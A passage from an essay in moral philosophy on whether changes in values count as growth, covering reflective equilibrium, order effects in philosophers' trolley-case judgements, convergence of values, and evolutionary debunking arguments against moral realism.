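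This rule is cruder than reflective equilibrium because it never lets Giovanni reconsider an earlier decision. Suppose instead that he looks at all three claims together and drops the one he is least sure of. If he is 95% sure of the first, 60% sure of the second and 80% sure of the third, he will drop the second whatever order he met them in.

But the order may have affected how sure he is. Someone who has just pictured a child drowning may find it hard to see why distance should matter, while someone who has bought suits for years with a clear conscience may be sure he did nothing wrong and look for a difference between the cases. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect which principles a person settles on. So letting people revise earlier steps removes one kind of path dependence, but the order in which they consider cases can still affect their conclusions by changing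 how sure they are of each judgment.

### Simulated reasoners

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the method into a computer model. The simulated reasoner has commitments, which are the claims it currently accepts, and a theory meant to systematise them. It alternates between revising the theory to suit the commitments and revising the commitments to suit the theory. DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary of the project, lists three aims the reasoner must balance. The theory should account for the commitments, it should be systematic, and the commitments should stay faithful to the ones the reasoner began with.

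In the model from *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021), the process always stops at a point where no further adjustment helps. One possible explanation is that each change must improve the overall balance and there are only finitely many positions to try, so the reasoner can never return to a position it has left. Beisbart, Betz and Brun also report that the mutual adjustment can improve a reasoner's commitments, which is a useful answer to people who thought the method was too vague to do anything. But the improvement is in how well the commitments fit together, and a simulated reasoner has no independent way to find out what people owe a drowning child, for example.

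Someone also has to decide how much each aim counts. A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why this matters. Suppose Giovanni adds a fourth opinion, that he may spend his evenings with friends rather than working overtime to pay for distant children's medicine. He is considering two theories. The strict theory has one principle, that you must give up any luxury if doing so would save a life. It fits two of his four opinions, the first and third. The relaxed theory has two principles, that you must rescue people in front of you and that otherwise you may do as you like. It fits three of the four, all except the third.

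Score each theory's fit as the share of opinions it matches, and its simplicity as 1 divided by the number of principles. If fit has weight w and simplicity has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Strict: 0.5w + 1(1 − w) = 1 − 0.5w

Relaxed: 0.75w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.25w

The relaxed theory scores higher if w is greater than two thirds. At w = 0.8 it scores 0.7 and the strict theory scores 0.6, while at w = 0.5 the strict theory scores 0.75 and the relaxed theory 0.625. The four opinions don't determine which weight to use, so two people could start with the same opinions, make no mistakes, and still disagree permanently about what they owe to distant children because one of them cares more about simplicity.

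Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) later simulated a community of such reasoners in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* to find out when its members would come to share an equilibrium. Their model guaranteed that each member would reach an equilibrium of their own. They tried many constraints on how the members deliberated, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

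Simulated reasoners are much simpler than people, and results like these can depend on details of the program. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, have begun to test formal models of this kind numerically. Still, the simulations show that people who each eventually stop changing their minds won't necessarily agree with one another.

### Order effects in philosophers

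Real people might do better than simulated ones, particularly if they reason about ethics for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this using cases most philosophers know well. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can flip a switch to divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. Many people think flipping the switch is fine but pushing the person is wrong.

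Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed philosophers and two comparison groups such cases in different orders. People who saw Push first usually said pushing was bad, then tended to say flipping the switch was just as bad. People who saw Switch first were more likely to accept flipping the switch, but didn't then accept pushing. Among the philosophers, 73% rated the two cases the same if they saw Push first, compared with 54% if they saw Switch first. The order affected the philosophers about as much as the comparison groups.

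The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing one. It could explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, describes a larger shift when the order of each of two pairs of cases favoured the same response. Endorsement was 70% with one arrangement and 28% with the other. Among people with a philosophy PhD who specialised in ethics or were competent in it, the figures were 62% and 29%.

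Schwitzgebel thinks many of these philosophers were rationalising, by choosing a principle to suit verdicts that the order had influenced. The philosophers themselves would find this hard to distinguish from reflective equilibrium, in which people also look for principles that fit their judgements. One commenter on his post objected that he was treating a proper method of ethics as a fallacy. But people who are rationalising rely on something they would dismiss as irrelevant if they noticed it.

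Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the order effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second.

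Expertise in ethics didn't make philosophers less sensitive to the order of the cases either. When the researchers combined Push with a similar case in which a trapdoor drops the victim, 26% of the ethics specialists rated Switch and the other case equally if they saw Switch first, and 56% did if they saw it second. Among the other philosophers, 42% and 52% did. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on such cases were no steadier than the rest.

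Wording made an even bigger difference. Participants read about a disaster that would kill hundreds of people, and chose between a plan that would certainly save some of them and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the description gave the number who would die, but only 32% did when it gave the equivalent number who would be saved. David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference more reasonable. The researchers reply that experts should know the numbers are meant to be exact.

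The second study did not replicate one important result, that the order of cases affects which principles philosophers endorse. It found no clear difference in endorsement of the doctrine of double effect between philosophers who saw Switch first (59%) and those who saw it second (62%). The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, but there is stronger evidence that it changes their judgements of cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later research has confirmed the effect on judgements.

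A shift of 20 or 30 percentage points could occur even if most of the philosophers would have given the same answers in either order. Regina Rini also finds it odd that experts would need to work out a fresh answer. Peter Singer, for example, has written about the drowning child for more than forty years, and if asked about it at a conference, he would remember what he thinks. Schwitzgebel agrees that one questionnaire is unlikely to have a lasting effect on anyone. But he worries that many experts would judge the same case differently on different days, and that reflective equilibrium starts from these judgements.

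Order could have a lasting effect if a whole profession met the cases in the same order. In a passage he quoted in reply to Schwitzgebel's post, Michael Otsuka discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, in which the side-track curves back towards the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Moral philosophers widely think diverting it is permissible, and Otsuka wondered whether this is because they met the case after Switch. He showed students a case like Push first, followed by a new looping case, and most of those who gave an opinion said killing the one was wrong in both.

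That evidence is weak because it comes from a show of hands in a lecture course and concerns a different looping case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on these problems and saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions. But Otsuka's suggestion is a reminder that experts who agree may all have read the same things in the same order.

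### The coherent Caligula

Someone unaffected by order could still begin with terrible values. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. His judgements, principles and plans fit together perfectly, so looking for contradictions would not change him. Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, accepts that this Caligula would not be mistaken by his own standards. She adds that he would be very unlike any human being we know, and that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him.

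Richard Brandt, who proposed cognitive psychotherapy, raised a more general version of this worry. He argued that nobody has explained why the strength of a person's moral convictions should correspond to how credible they are. If it doesn't, removing the contradictions among those convictions may only produce a more coherent fiction.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random. He may be calm, well informed and confident, and have nothing to gain, so his judgement would pass all of Rawls's tests. They discuss a remedy, which is to start only from judgements that are already justified. Defenders of the method mostly reject this because they think reflection is how we should work out what counts as justified. The remedy also wouldn't help us with Mira and Tomas, who disagree about which of their judgements are justified.

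In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun accept part of Brandt's point. They argue that enough of a person's commitments must have some credibility that does not come from coherence. A comparison with witnesses shows why this might work. If three people who don't know each other describe the same car leaving a robbery, their agreement is good evidence even if each has poor eyesight, but not if all three were guessing. Coherence can therefore strengthen credibility that is already there, but it can't create it. We would still need a reason to think that Mira's judgement about a stranger's pain has some initial credibility and that Caligula's delight in that pain has none.

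Another reply is that wide reflection brings in more evidence. This is a good answer to many ordinary cases of prejudice. A man who refuses to help the poor because he thinks they are all lazy can test that belief, and may change his mind if he meets some of them. Carl Knight adds that scientists sometimes reach unreasonable conclusions too, if they refuse to give up a belief such as creationism, and we don't blame the scientific method for that. However, a creationist has to explain away fossils, while Caligula can accept every fact about his victims, including how much they suffer, and want to hurt them for exactly that reason.

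We could also try to exclude Caligula using the method's own rules, but this would fail if he terrified everyone else and stayed calm himself. Rawls tells people to discard judgements they make when they are frightened, so a morality that kept everyone terrified would leave nobody able to use the method properly, whereas a calm Caligula could still use it.

Even sensible rules about which judgements to start from can keep bad values in place. Rawls suggests setting aside judgements that people make with hesitation. Knight imagines someone with firm far-right commitments and a hesitant attraction to equality and liberty. Rawls's rule would discard the judgements most likely to improve him. The younger Mira's first doubts about ignoring strangers were presumably hesitant too, while her loyalty was not.

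T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, doesn't think reaching it proves a person right. If two careful people end up with different principles, he suggests looking for where their reasoning diverged. They may have started with different judgements, considered different principles, or changed different things when they found a conflict. We can then ask at each point whether one of them would now choose differently. Tomas may never have considered living mainly for his friends while giving a little to strangers, and he might prefer this once someone described it. If he and Mira disagreed from the start about whether a stranger's pain matters, the comparison would at least show them that.

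Singer complains that a method that can absorb every criticism in this way is nearly empty. Scanlon largely agrees but sees this as a virtue, since the method doesn't rule out any source of justification in advance. That openness is reasonable to want in a method of inquiry, and it makes it less surprising that Mira and Tomas could both follow the method faithfully.

### The case against expecting agreement

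In a 2025 Forethought essay on convergence, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a future in which each person could use AI to run billions of simulated reflections, some lasting the equivalent of millions of years. They accept that this would reduce moral disagreement, since much of it comes from factual disagreement or from errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out, and AI systems could correct many of these. But they think even this much reflection would be unlikely to bring most people to the same view of what makes the future good.

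People today seem to agree about a lot, including the value of health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support building a hospital. But if they could design whole lives, the first might choose undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might find that horrifying.

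Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may be right, but they and everyone else didn't reach this agreement by reflecting independently.

People have also reflected very little so far, so if reflection is like the random walk described earlier, agreement today is weak evidence of agreement later. People's values could still converge if something steered reflection towards the same values, just as the walkers would meet if the ground sloped towards one valley. Moral realists and their opponents disagree about whether anything steers reflection in this way.

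If there is no such slope, Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is that moral theories leave many questions open. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which of countless possible experiences are best, and what kinds of brains or computers produce those experiences most efficiently. People with more complicated theories have to agree on even more, such as how much beauty or knowledge is worth how much happiness. The preferences humans share are far too vague to settle these questions.

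Methods of reflection also leave choices open, like Giovanni's choice of weights. People have to decide how much to trust their first reactions, whether to care about simplicity, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why everyone should make these choices the same way if none is objectively correct. The problem of who selects the method therefore arises again.

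These two arguments are strongest against the claim that careful reasoners would agree very precisely. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough that nearly all of them could get almost the best possible future, and they assume that small differences in values could make that impossible. Mira and Tomas disagree about something much cruder. People could reach many different theories of happiness through reflection and still all think that a stranger's pain counts for something.

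AI advisers might not lead people to the same values either, because people could choose advisers with different training and personalities. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and most people might treat an AI adviser the same way. Tomas could ask for one that took the importance of his circle for granted. Even a completely honest adviser might fail to persuade him. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over anyone else. But you would probably still buy the present. They liken explaining such conclusions to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

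They think very little or very broad convergence is more likely than a world where humans all agree with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Very different minds could come to agree if the arguments for one view were much stronger, or if having a good experience made any creature inclined to see it as good. Our shared humanity alone is unlikely to lead to such agreement. They don't conclude that reflection is useless or that nobody will agree.

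### What some agreement would support

How strongly agreement on part of morality counts as evidence depends on how people reached it. Suppose a careful person has an 80% chance of accepting a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If five people reflect separately and all accept it, their agreement is 32 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because (0.8 ÷ 0.4)⁵ = 32. If four of them copied the fifth, it is only twice as likely. If, as Brandt feared, reflection leads people to the claim equally often whether it is true or false, agreement among any number of them is no evidence for it.

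Agreement means most when people started from different values, met the arguments in different orders and had no reason to please one another. If Mira, Tomas, a monk and a banker all concluded after years apart that cruelty for fun is wrong, their agreement would be hard to explain as an accident of upbringing, though they might still share a bias that comes from being human. But if everyone in the world joined a circle like Tomas's and came to care only about their friends, they would all agree even though nobody would help anyone outside their own circle.

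Agreement can be useful even if it isn't evidence of truth. In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for different reasons. Mira and Tomas might both accept that nobody should lie to newcomers or punish people for leaving, Mira because she cares about strangers and Tomas because he wants friends who chose to stay. They could then use those rules to examine how each had changed, without first settling what they owe strangers.

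People can also cooperate while their values still differ. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and in return Annie stops littering. Tomas could likewise send a little money to famine relief each month if Mira agreed to visit a lonely member of his circle. Each would think the world had improved, and an observer might wrongly think they had come to agree. Such deals are harder when people want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, such as when two believers each want the only temple for a different god. Threats could make things worse, since someone who doesn't care about animals could extract money from someone who does by threatening to mistreat them.

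If Mira and Tomas never agree, that would not show that either is corrupt. Scanlon allows that two different equilibria can be equally justified, and there may be more than one good way to divide a life between friends and strangers. Even if only one of them can be right, the other may have made an honest mistake, as Giovanni could by hearing three claims in an unlucky order. Mira's disagreement with everyone she grew up with would not count against her either, because the first person in any community to notice that it is doing something wrong will disagree with everyone else there.

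## If there are moral truths, can we tell whether a change brings us closer to them?

If strangers' suffering really has a claim on everyone, then Mira noticed something her community had missed, however many of them disagree with her. A moral realist can say that this is why she has grown. On this view, growth is a change towards moral truth that happens because the person is in contact with that truth, so a lucky change doesn't count. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but hasn't found out the time, and Mira would be in the same position if she had chosen her new values by tossing a coin.

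Realists disagree about whether this contact comes through observation, a special moral sense, or reasoning like that used in mathematics. But even a correct definition of growth might not give Mira a test she could use. Gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom, yet people tested gold with acid for centuries before anyone had heard of protons. Mira has a definition but no comparable test. As Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) points out, we have some idea which moral arguments people find convincing, but no theory of which ones they are right to find convincing.

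Nobody can hold a value next to the truth and see whether they match. Philosophers therefore often ask where the value came from.

### Explaining a belief away

If a teacher taught you when Rutherford Hayes was president, the origin of your belief supports it, because competent teachers try to teach what is true. If a careless hypnotist gave you the belief, its origin undermines it, although the date might still be right. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, credits this contrast to Sharon Street, a leading defender of debunking arguments in ethics. Such arguments try to show that a belief came from something more like the hypnotist. They have roughly this form:

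1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. The process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no other good reason to hold it.
4. So the person should stop relying on it.

The argument does not show that the belief is false. Tomas might be right that he owes strangers nothing, even if the circle would have convinced him of it whether or not it was true.

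A debunker also has to give evidence of error, not just raise the possibility of it. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, compares a philosophical sceptic, who says your eyes might be deceiving you but has done no tests, with an optometrist whose tests suggest you are colour-blind. Most people ignore the sceptic but would be foolish to ignore the optometrist. The best-known debunkers of morality claim to have similar evidence from evolutionary biology.

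### Street's dilemma and Joyce's pill

Most people believe that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection explains much of this pattern. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to go closer, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. On her account, we didn't inherit finished moral opinions from this process. Selection acted on older tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's apparent feeling that it should help another that groomed it, and these tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they sometimes had to kill another male's offspring, and our considered moral views would probably differ too.

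Street then asks realists how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, forming values under these pressures is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. You would arrive only by luck, and in the same way, most of our moral beliefs would probably be wrong.

If there is a relation, Street argues, realists must say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. She thinks this is bad science. Noticing a fire helps an animal avoid being burned, but it is much harder to see how noticing an independent fact about duty would help it survive. A simpler explanation is that ancestors who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of those children lived. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was accurate.

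Street's evolutionary explanation also covers moral beliefs that many people now reject. Humans tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. Street suggests that this tendency directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A moral realist who thinks the belief is false can hardly explain it by saying that our ancestors detected its truth.

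Street argues against realism, but she doesn't recommend giving up on values. Evolution helped shape our attitudes, and if those attitudes determine what is valuable, no coincidence needs explaining. She admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about her hypotheses and those of another debunker, Richard Joyce.

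In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that your belief came only from this pill, you should suspend judgement until you had checked a history book. Joyce thinks natural selection gave humans the habit of thinking in moral terms because it helped them cooperate. A person who feels that she must keep a promise is more reliable than one who keeps it only when she feels like it. This could explain why people believe in duties even if there are none. Joyce concludes that we should be agnostic about whether anything is right or wrong unless we find independent evidence that duties exist. He can't avoid this conclusion the way Street does, because he thinks moral judgements claim an authority that doesn't depend on our attitudes.

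### Can realists explain the match?

Some realists think that a third factor could explain why our evolved beliefs match the moral truth even if neither affects the other, just as two clocks can agree because the same person set both. David Enoch proposes that this factor is the value of survival. As Leffler (2023) explains in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, evolution gave us beliefs that promote survival. If survival is good, those beliefs will tend to be roughly right, even though nothing in our history detected its goodness. Erik Wielenberg instead appeals to our mental capacities, which he argues both give us rights and lead us to believe that we have rights.

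Both replies assume a moral claim, either that survival is good or that creatures like us have rights. Street objects that this relies on the kind of belief she has called into question. Similarly, someone who has just failed a colour-vision test can't reassure the optometrist by pointing at a wall and saying it is obviously green.

Vavova replies that the demand for wholly independent support is too strong. If we set aside everything we learned through our senses, we could not show that they are reliable, and we would also have to set aside the theory of evolution. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, describes a similar objection. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it may also refute realism about reasons for belief. What we have reason to believe would then depend on our attitudes,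 which is much harder to accept than the same claim about reasons for action.

Vavova's other objection is that debunkers need moral premises. To show that we are probably mistaken, they have to show that the beliefs which helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones. An optometrist can show that you misread the colour of a card because she knows what colour it is, but a debunker who has put aside every moral belief has nothing to check ours against. If the debunker lets us keep some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and that children need care, we can use them to check the others, and many of our evolved beliefs will pass. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents this as a dilemma for the debunker, arguing that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs or we have one and can correct them. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*,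 also argues that the Darwinian dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. He argues that realists can answer Street whether a particular claim about value is true or false.

These replies work fairly well against the conclusion that we know nothing about right and wrong. They help much less in judging a change of values, because Mira and Tomas already agree that survival is good and that pain is bad for whoever feels it. They disagree about whether a stranger's pain gives them a duty, and would choose different cards for the test.

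### Can reasoning correct evolved judgements?

Perhaps people can use reason to correct the values evolution gave them, just as a sailor with a compass can reach Bermuda despite the wind. Our ancestors never needed calculus, but a general ability to reason let their descendants discover it, and the same ability might help us discover moral truths.

Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed people's values. But reflection tests some values by relying on others, and Street argues that if evolution distorted all our values, we are using distorted values to judge distorted values. Mathematicians can check their claims with proofs and physicists with experiments, but it is not clear what could serve as a check in ethics.

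Flawed judgements can still help us improve our values, just as people with poor eyesight helped to make the lenses that correct it. But those people could already see fairly well, so the comparison applies only if some of our starting judgements are roughly right. Street denies that realists are entitled to assume this, while Vavova thinks that nobody can do without such an assumption. If Vavova is correct, reasoning can improve our values, but we cannot prove that it has without relying on some of them.

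### Debunking only some values

A more modest debunker would use evolution to cast doubt only on particular values. The obvious target is favouring relatives and friends, which helped our ancestors pass on their genes. This argument would count against the younger Mira's values and the older Tomas's, but not the older Mira's.

In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer propose trusting a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers agree with it, and no evolutionary or other process unconnected to truth plausibly explains it. They think impartial benevolence passes this test. This is the principle, taken from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Natural selection would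 hardly favour giving your food to a stranger who will never repay you, so they suggest that we see the principle's truth through reason, as we do in mathematics. The special importance people attach to themselves and their families fails the test because evolution easily explains it.

Guy Kahane, in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), warns that this argument defeats itself. Evolution also explains our conviction that suffering is bad, since animals that minded being injured avoided injury. If an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty to one's family, it should discredit that conviction too, and without it we have much less reason to be impartially benevolent. If we may keep the conviction because suffering seems evidently bad, then a mother may also keep her belief that she owes more to her own child, which seems just as evident to her.

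De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that we know directly that pain is bad, by feeling it. This is plausible for our own pain. But Tomas can admit that his toothache is bad and still deny that a stranger's toothache gives him a reason to act, and feeling his own toothache won't show him whether he is right.

Concern for strangers may also have an unflattering explanation. Generous people gain a good reputation, which helps them find partners and allies. Or a photograph of a stranger's child may now trigger the feelings that once made parents respond to their own crying child. Mira would have to rule out such explanations before using evolution against Tomas. Selective debunking is legitimate when we have evidence that one belief has a worse history than another, but it is easy to investigate only the beliefs we already dislike.

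### Genealogies that support a value

The history of a value can also count in its favour. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), for example, Bernard Williams imagines a simple society whose members need information from one another, because someone on a hill can see a predator that people in the valley can't. They need each other to be careful about what they believe and honest about what they report. But someone who was honest only when it benefited them would be unreliable, so they need people to value truthfulness for its own sake. Most people who understand this explanation can go on being truthful without embarrassment, because it doesn't make truthfulness look like a trick.

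Matthieu Queloz develops the method in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021). He looks for the practical need that an idea first met and asks whether we still have that need. On this approach, a value with a humble origin can still deserve our confidence.

Tomas could tell such a story about devotion. Everyone is sometimes ill or in trouble, and then they need friends who will stay even when staying leaves them worse off. People who calculated the benefits of each friendship would make poor friends, so it is good that some people love their friends for their own sake. This supports his love for the circle, but it supports his indifference to everyone else only if friends must ignore strangers to be reliable.

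A belief can meet a need without being true. Many grieving people need to believe that they will see the dead again, but their need is no evidence that they will. So if Mira says that people far away need help and that someone has to care enough to give it, she hasn't shown a realist that her belief is true. Williams's story about truthfulness resembles the story about the teacher only if meeting the need somehow depends on getting the moral facts right.

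### What explains the two changes?

We can at least ask whether self-interest, status or the reasons they give best explains why Mira and Tomas changed. Self-interest seems to explain Tomas's change well, since he no longer sends money abroad or lies awake feeling guilty, and he has friends who look after him. It seems to explain Mira's less well, since she gives away more than she used to and has quarrelled with her family. But she also escaped some tedious duties at home, and sacrifice proves little, because people have given all they owned to worthless sects.

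Elster's idea of moving people to new surroundings could also show how much status matters. If Mira moved to a town where people thought it pretentious to worry about foreigners, she might go on giving anonymously or lose interest. Tomas might take up famine relief as soon as his friends did, which would suggest he had wanted their approval all along.

A person who responds to reasons should also be able to reject a bad argument for something they believe. We could give Mira a moving appeal from a charity whose programme doesn't work. If she sends the money anyway, she may care more about feeling generous than about the people she wants to help. If Tomas finds a new objection to helping strangers each time we answer the last, his conclusion probably doesn't depend on any of the objections.

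The three explanations can be true together. A scientist may work hard because she wants a prize, and her results can still be right. Tomas may have gone to the first meeting because he was lonely and then learned something there about friendship. Someone who responds well to reasons may still be pursuing something unimportant. A good chess player notices every reason to move her bishop, but her skill doesn't show that chess matters.

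### Has the world been moving towards the truth?

Perhaps the evidence is clearer for whole societies. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that moral truth best explains a worldwide trend towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity, and opposes needless violence and coercion. He points out that Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1804 the sitting US vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel, which would be unthinkable now. No country in 1800 was a real democracy by modern standards, but about half were democracies when Huemer wrote. Attitudes to slavery, torture, conquest and women's rights also became more liberal.

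Huemer thinks evolution can't explain the spread of liberal values. If these values helped people reproduce, it is strange that they spread only in the last few centuries. If they didn't, evolution explains only the older values. And if they have only recently become useful for reproduction, genes for them could not have spread fast enough. Racism declined in the 1960s, for example, but not because racists had started having fewer children. Perhaps the same genes make people harsh when they are poor and liberal when they are secure. Huemer replies that aristocrats were secure for centuries and still oppressed everyone else.

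He also doubts that the trend is a series of cultural accidents, because the changes fit together, have continued for centuries and have reached nearly every country. He thinks the trend happens because some people see moral errors slightly better than their neighbours do. These people tend to be more rational and influential than average, so they often persuade others, and the next reformers start from a better position. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but could not accept tolerating atheists. Once people had accepted the tolerance Locke defended, they could more easily see that atheists deserved it too.

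Huemer believes that moral facts have no physical effects, so he needs to show how the injustice of slavery could help explain its abolition. He answers that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time and that people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust. Given that slavery is unjust, we could therefore have predicted that people would eventually abolish it. He compares this with mathematics, where we seem to have reliable beliefs about numbers even though numbers have no physical effects.

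There are other ways to explain a wide and coherent trend. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the rise of liberalism may have been a single large trend that happened by accident. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies, or countries may have adopted similar values because conformity made trade easier and war less likely. Any of these could affect many issues at once, so Huemer's rivals don't need to assume a separate coincidence for each reform.

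Huemer's reformers don't settle whether a change brings us closer to moral truth, because influential people can spread mistakes too. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers in Europe and America supported eugenics. Huemer could say that people later corrected this error, but he can call it a correction only by relying on the values that prevailed. Moorhouse and MacAskill's point about modern values applies here, since the trend Huemer praises also produced the standards he uses to judge it.

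They also think changes for the worse are easy to overlook. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. This is awkward for Huemer, who finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. He could answer that farming practices have got worse while attitudes to animals have not.

Animals may nevertheless be a useful test of Huemer's theory. Women and colonised peoples could protest, strike and make themselves hard to ignore, whereas chickens can't. If people made sacrifices to treat chickens much better, with no economic advantage and no pressure from abroad, Huemer's explanation would look better than its rivals. Similarly, if liberal values prevail because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, they might fade in a world where AI had made human labour worthless. Someone who thinks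 these values prevail because they are true would have more reason to expect them to last.

### The contingency challenge

Leffler accepts that there has been moral progress, and even that much of it was towards liberal values, but he uses it to argue against Huemer's kind of realism. This is non-naturalism, which holds that moral facts are independent of our minds, have no effects, and are known through a kind of rational intuition. His argument appeals to all the social and psychological influences that don't reliably lead people to such facts, rather than to natural selection. These influences include prejudice, copying one's own group, and saying what will impress others.

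Recent moral change has been too fast and too detailed for evolution to explain, so Leffler thinks these influences account for much of what people now believe. If these influences have no connection to the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in, our beliefs are probably wrong. If they are connected, non-naturalists have to explain how, and Leffler thinks any such explanation will be worse than one from the social sciences. For example, we might suppose that trade between countries makes war less likely because it makes their people think better of one another. We can test this by looking for more peaceful relations where trade has grown. Huemer's theory gives us no way to predict when a reformer will intuit a moral truth, or to tell that intuition from a confident mistake.

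Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, likewise advises debunkers to draw on history as well as biology. Drawing on history makes third-factor replies harder to use. Humans share one evolutionary past, so a single fact, such as the value of survival, might connect that past to morality. But societies have believed almost anything about morality, and Leffler finds it extremely implausible that a single factor could connect all those beliefs to the truth.

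Leffler counts an influence as contingent if it doesn't reliably lead to moral truth. A non-naturalist could object to this definition because social influences can be reliable, as a good teacher's are. Huemer thinks that our society passes on some moral knowledge, as it passes on the age of the Earth. To refute him, Leffler has to show that the influences behind our present values are unreliable, and listing prejudices does not show this about every reformer. But Leffler is right that Huemer has no independent evidence that anyone's moral intuition works well, whereas geologists can check the age of the Earth with different methods.

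### Moral facts as causes

Some realists, including Cornell realists, avoid the problem by holding that moral facts are natural facts with ordinary effects. On this view, slavery's badness could have helped to cause its abolition. Suppose an institution's injustice consists partly in the suffering and humiliation it causes. People who suffer resist, escape, and tell others what happened to them, and some of those who listen change their minds. Leffler holds that his challenge doesn't threaten this view, because it uses moral facts in the same sort of explanation that social scientists already use.

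Street thinks this only moves the difficulty. If badness is identical to some natural fact, we still need to know which one, and evolution has influenced our opinions about that too. She grants that selection may have made us good at noticing certain natural facts, as it made us good at noticing fires, but it doesn't follow that badness consists in those facts. A naturalist who replies that our attitudes determine which natural fact badness is identical to is no longer a realist in her sense.

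The suffering alone might also explain the resistance, without any appeal to injustice. People often resist when they lose something they value, whether or not they deserved to keep it. Slave owners resented losing their power, and some fought to keep it, but few would take their anger as a sign that abolition was wrong. We already have to know something about justice to decide whose resistance responds to an injustice.

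Mira can trace her present values back to a famine. People starved, a survivor wrote about it, and Mira read the account and began to care. If nobody had starved, the survivor would have had no famine to write about, so Mira's concern is connected to real suffering in a way that a belief from a pill would not be. Tomas can likewise trace the evenings he spent at a friend's bedside back to her illness. He can also accept every step in Mira's account of how the famine changed her and still ask why it gave her a duty to people she had never met.

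## Can there be moral progress without moral truths?
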